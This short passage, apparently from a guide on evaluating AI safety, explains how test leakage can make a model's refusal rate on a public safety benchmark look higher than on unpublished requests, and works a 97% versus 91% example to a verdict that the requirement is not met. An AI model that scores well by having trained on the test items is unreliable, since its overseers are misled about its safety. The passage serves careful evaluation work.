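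Other safety tests give higher scores for good behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime, so leakage can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer requires a refusal rate of 95%, and the model refuses 97% of the requests in a public test but 91% of 500 unpublished ones. The 95% interval for the unpublished requests is about 88% to 94%, which is below the required rate, so the evaluator should write, "The model does not meet the requirement. We do not count the public test result towards it because the model may have trained on those requests." If the evaluator had only the public result, they should write that nobody has yet shown that the model meets the requirement.
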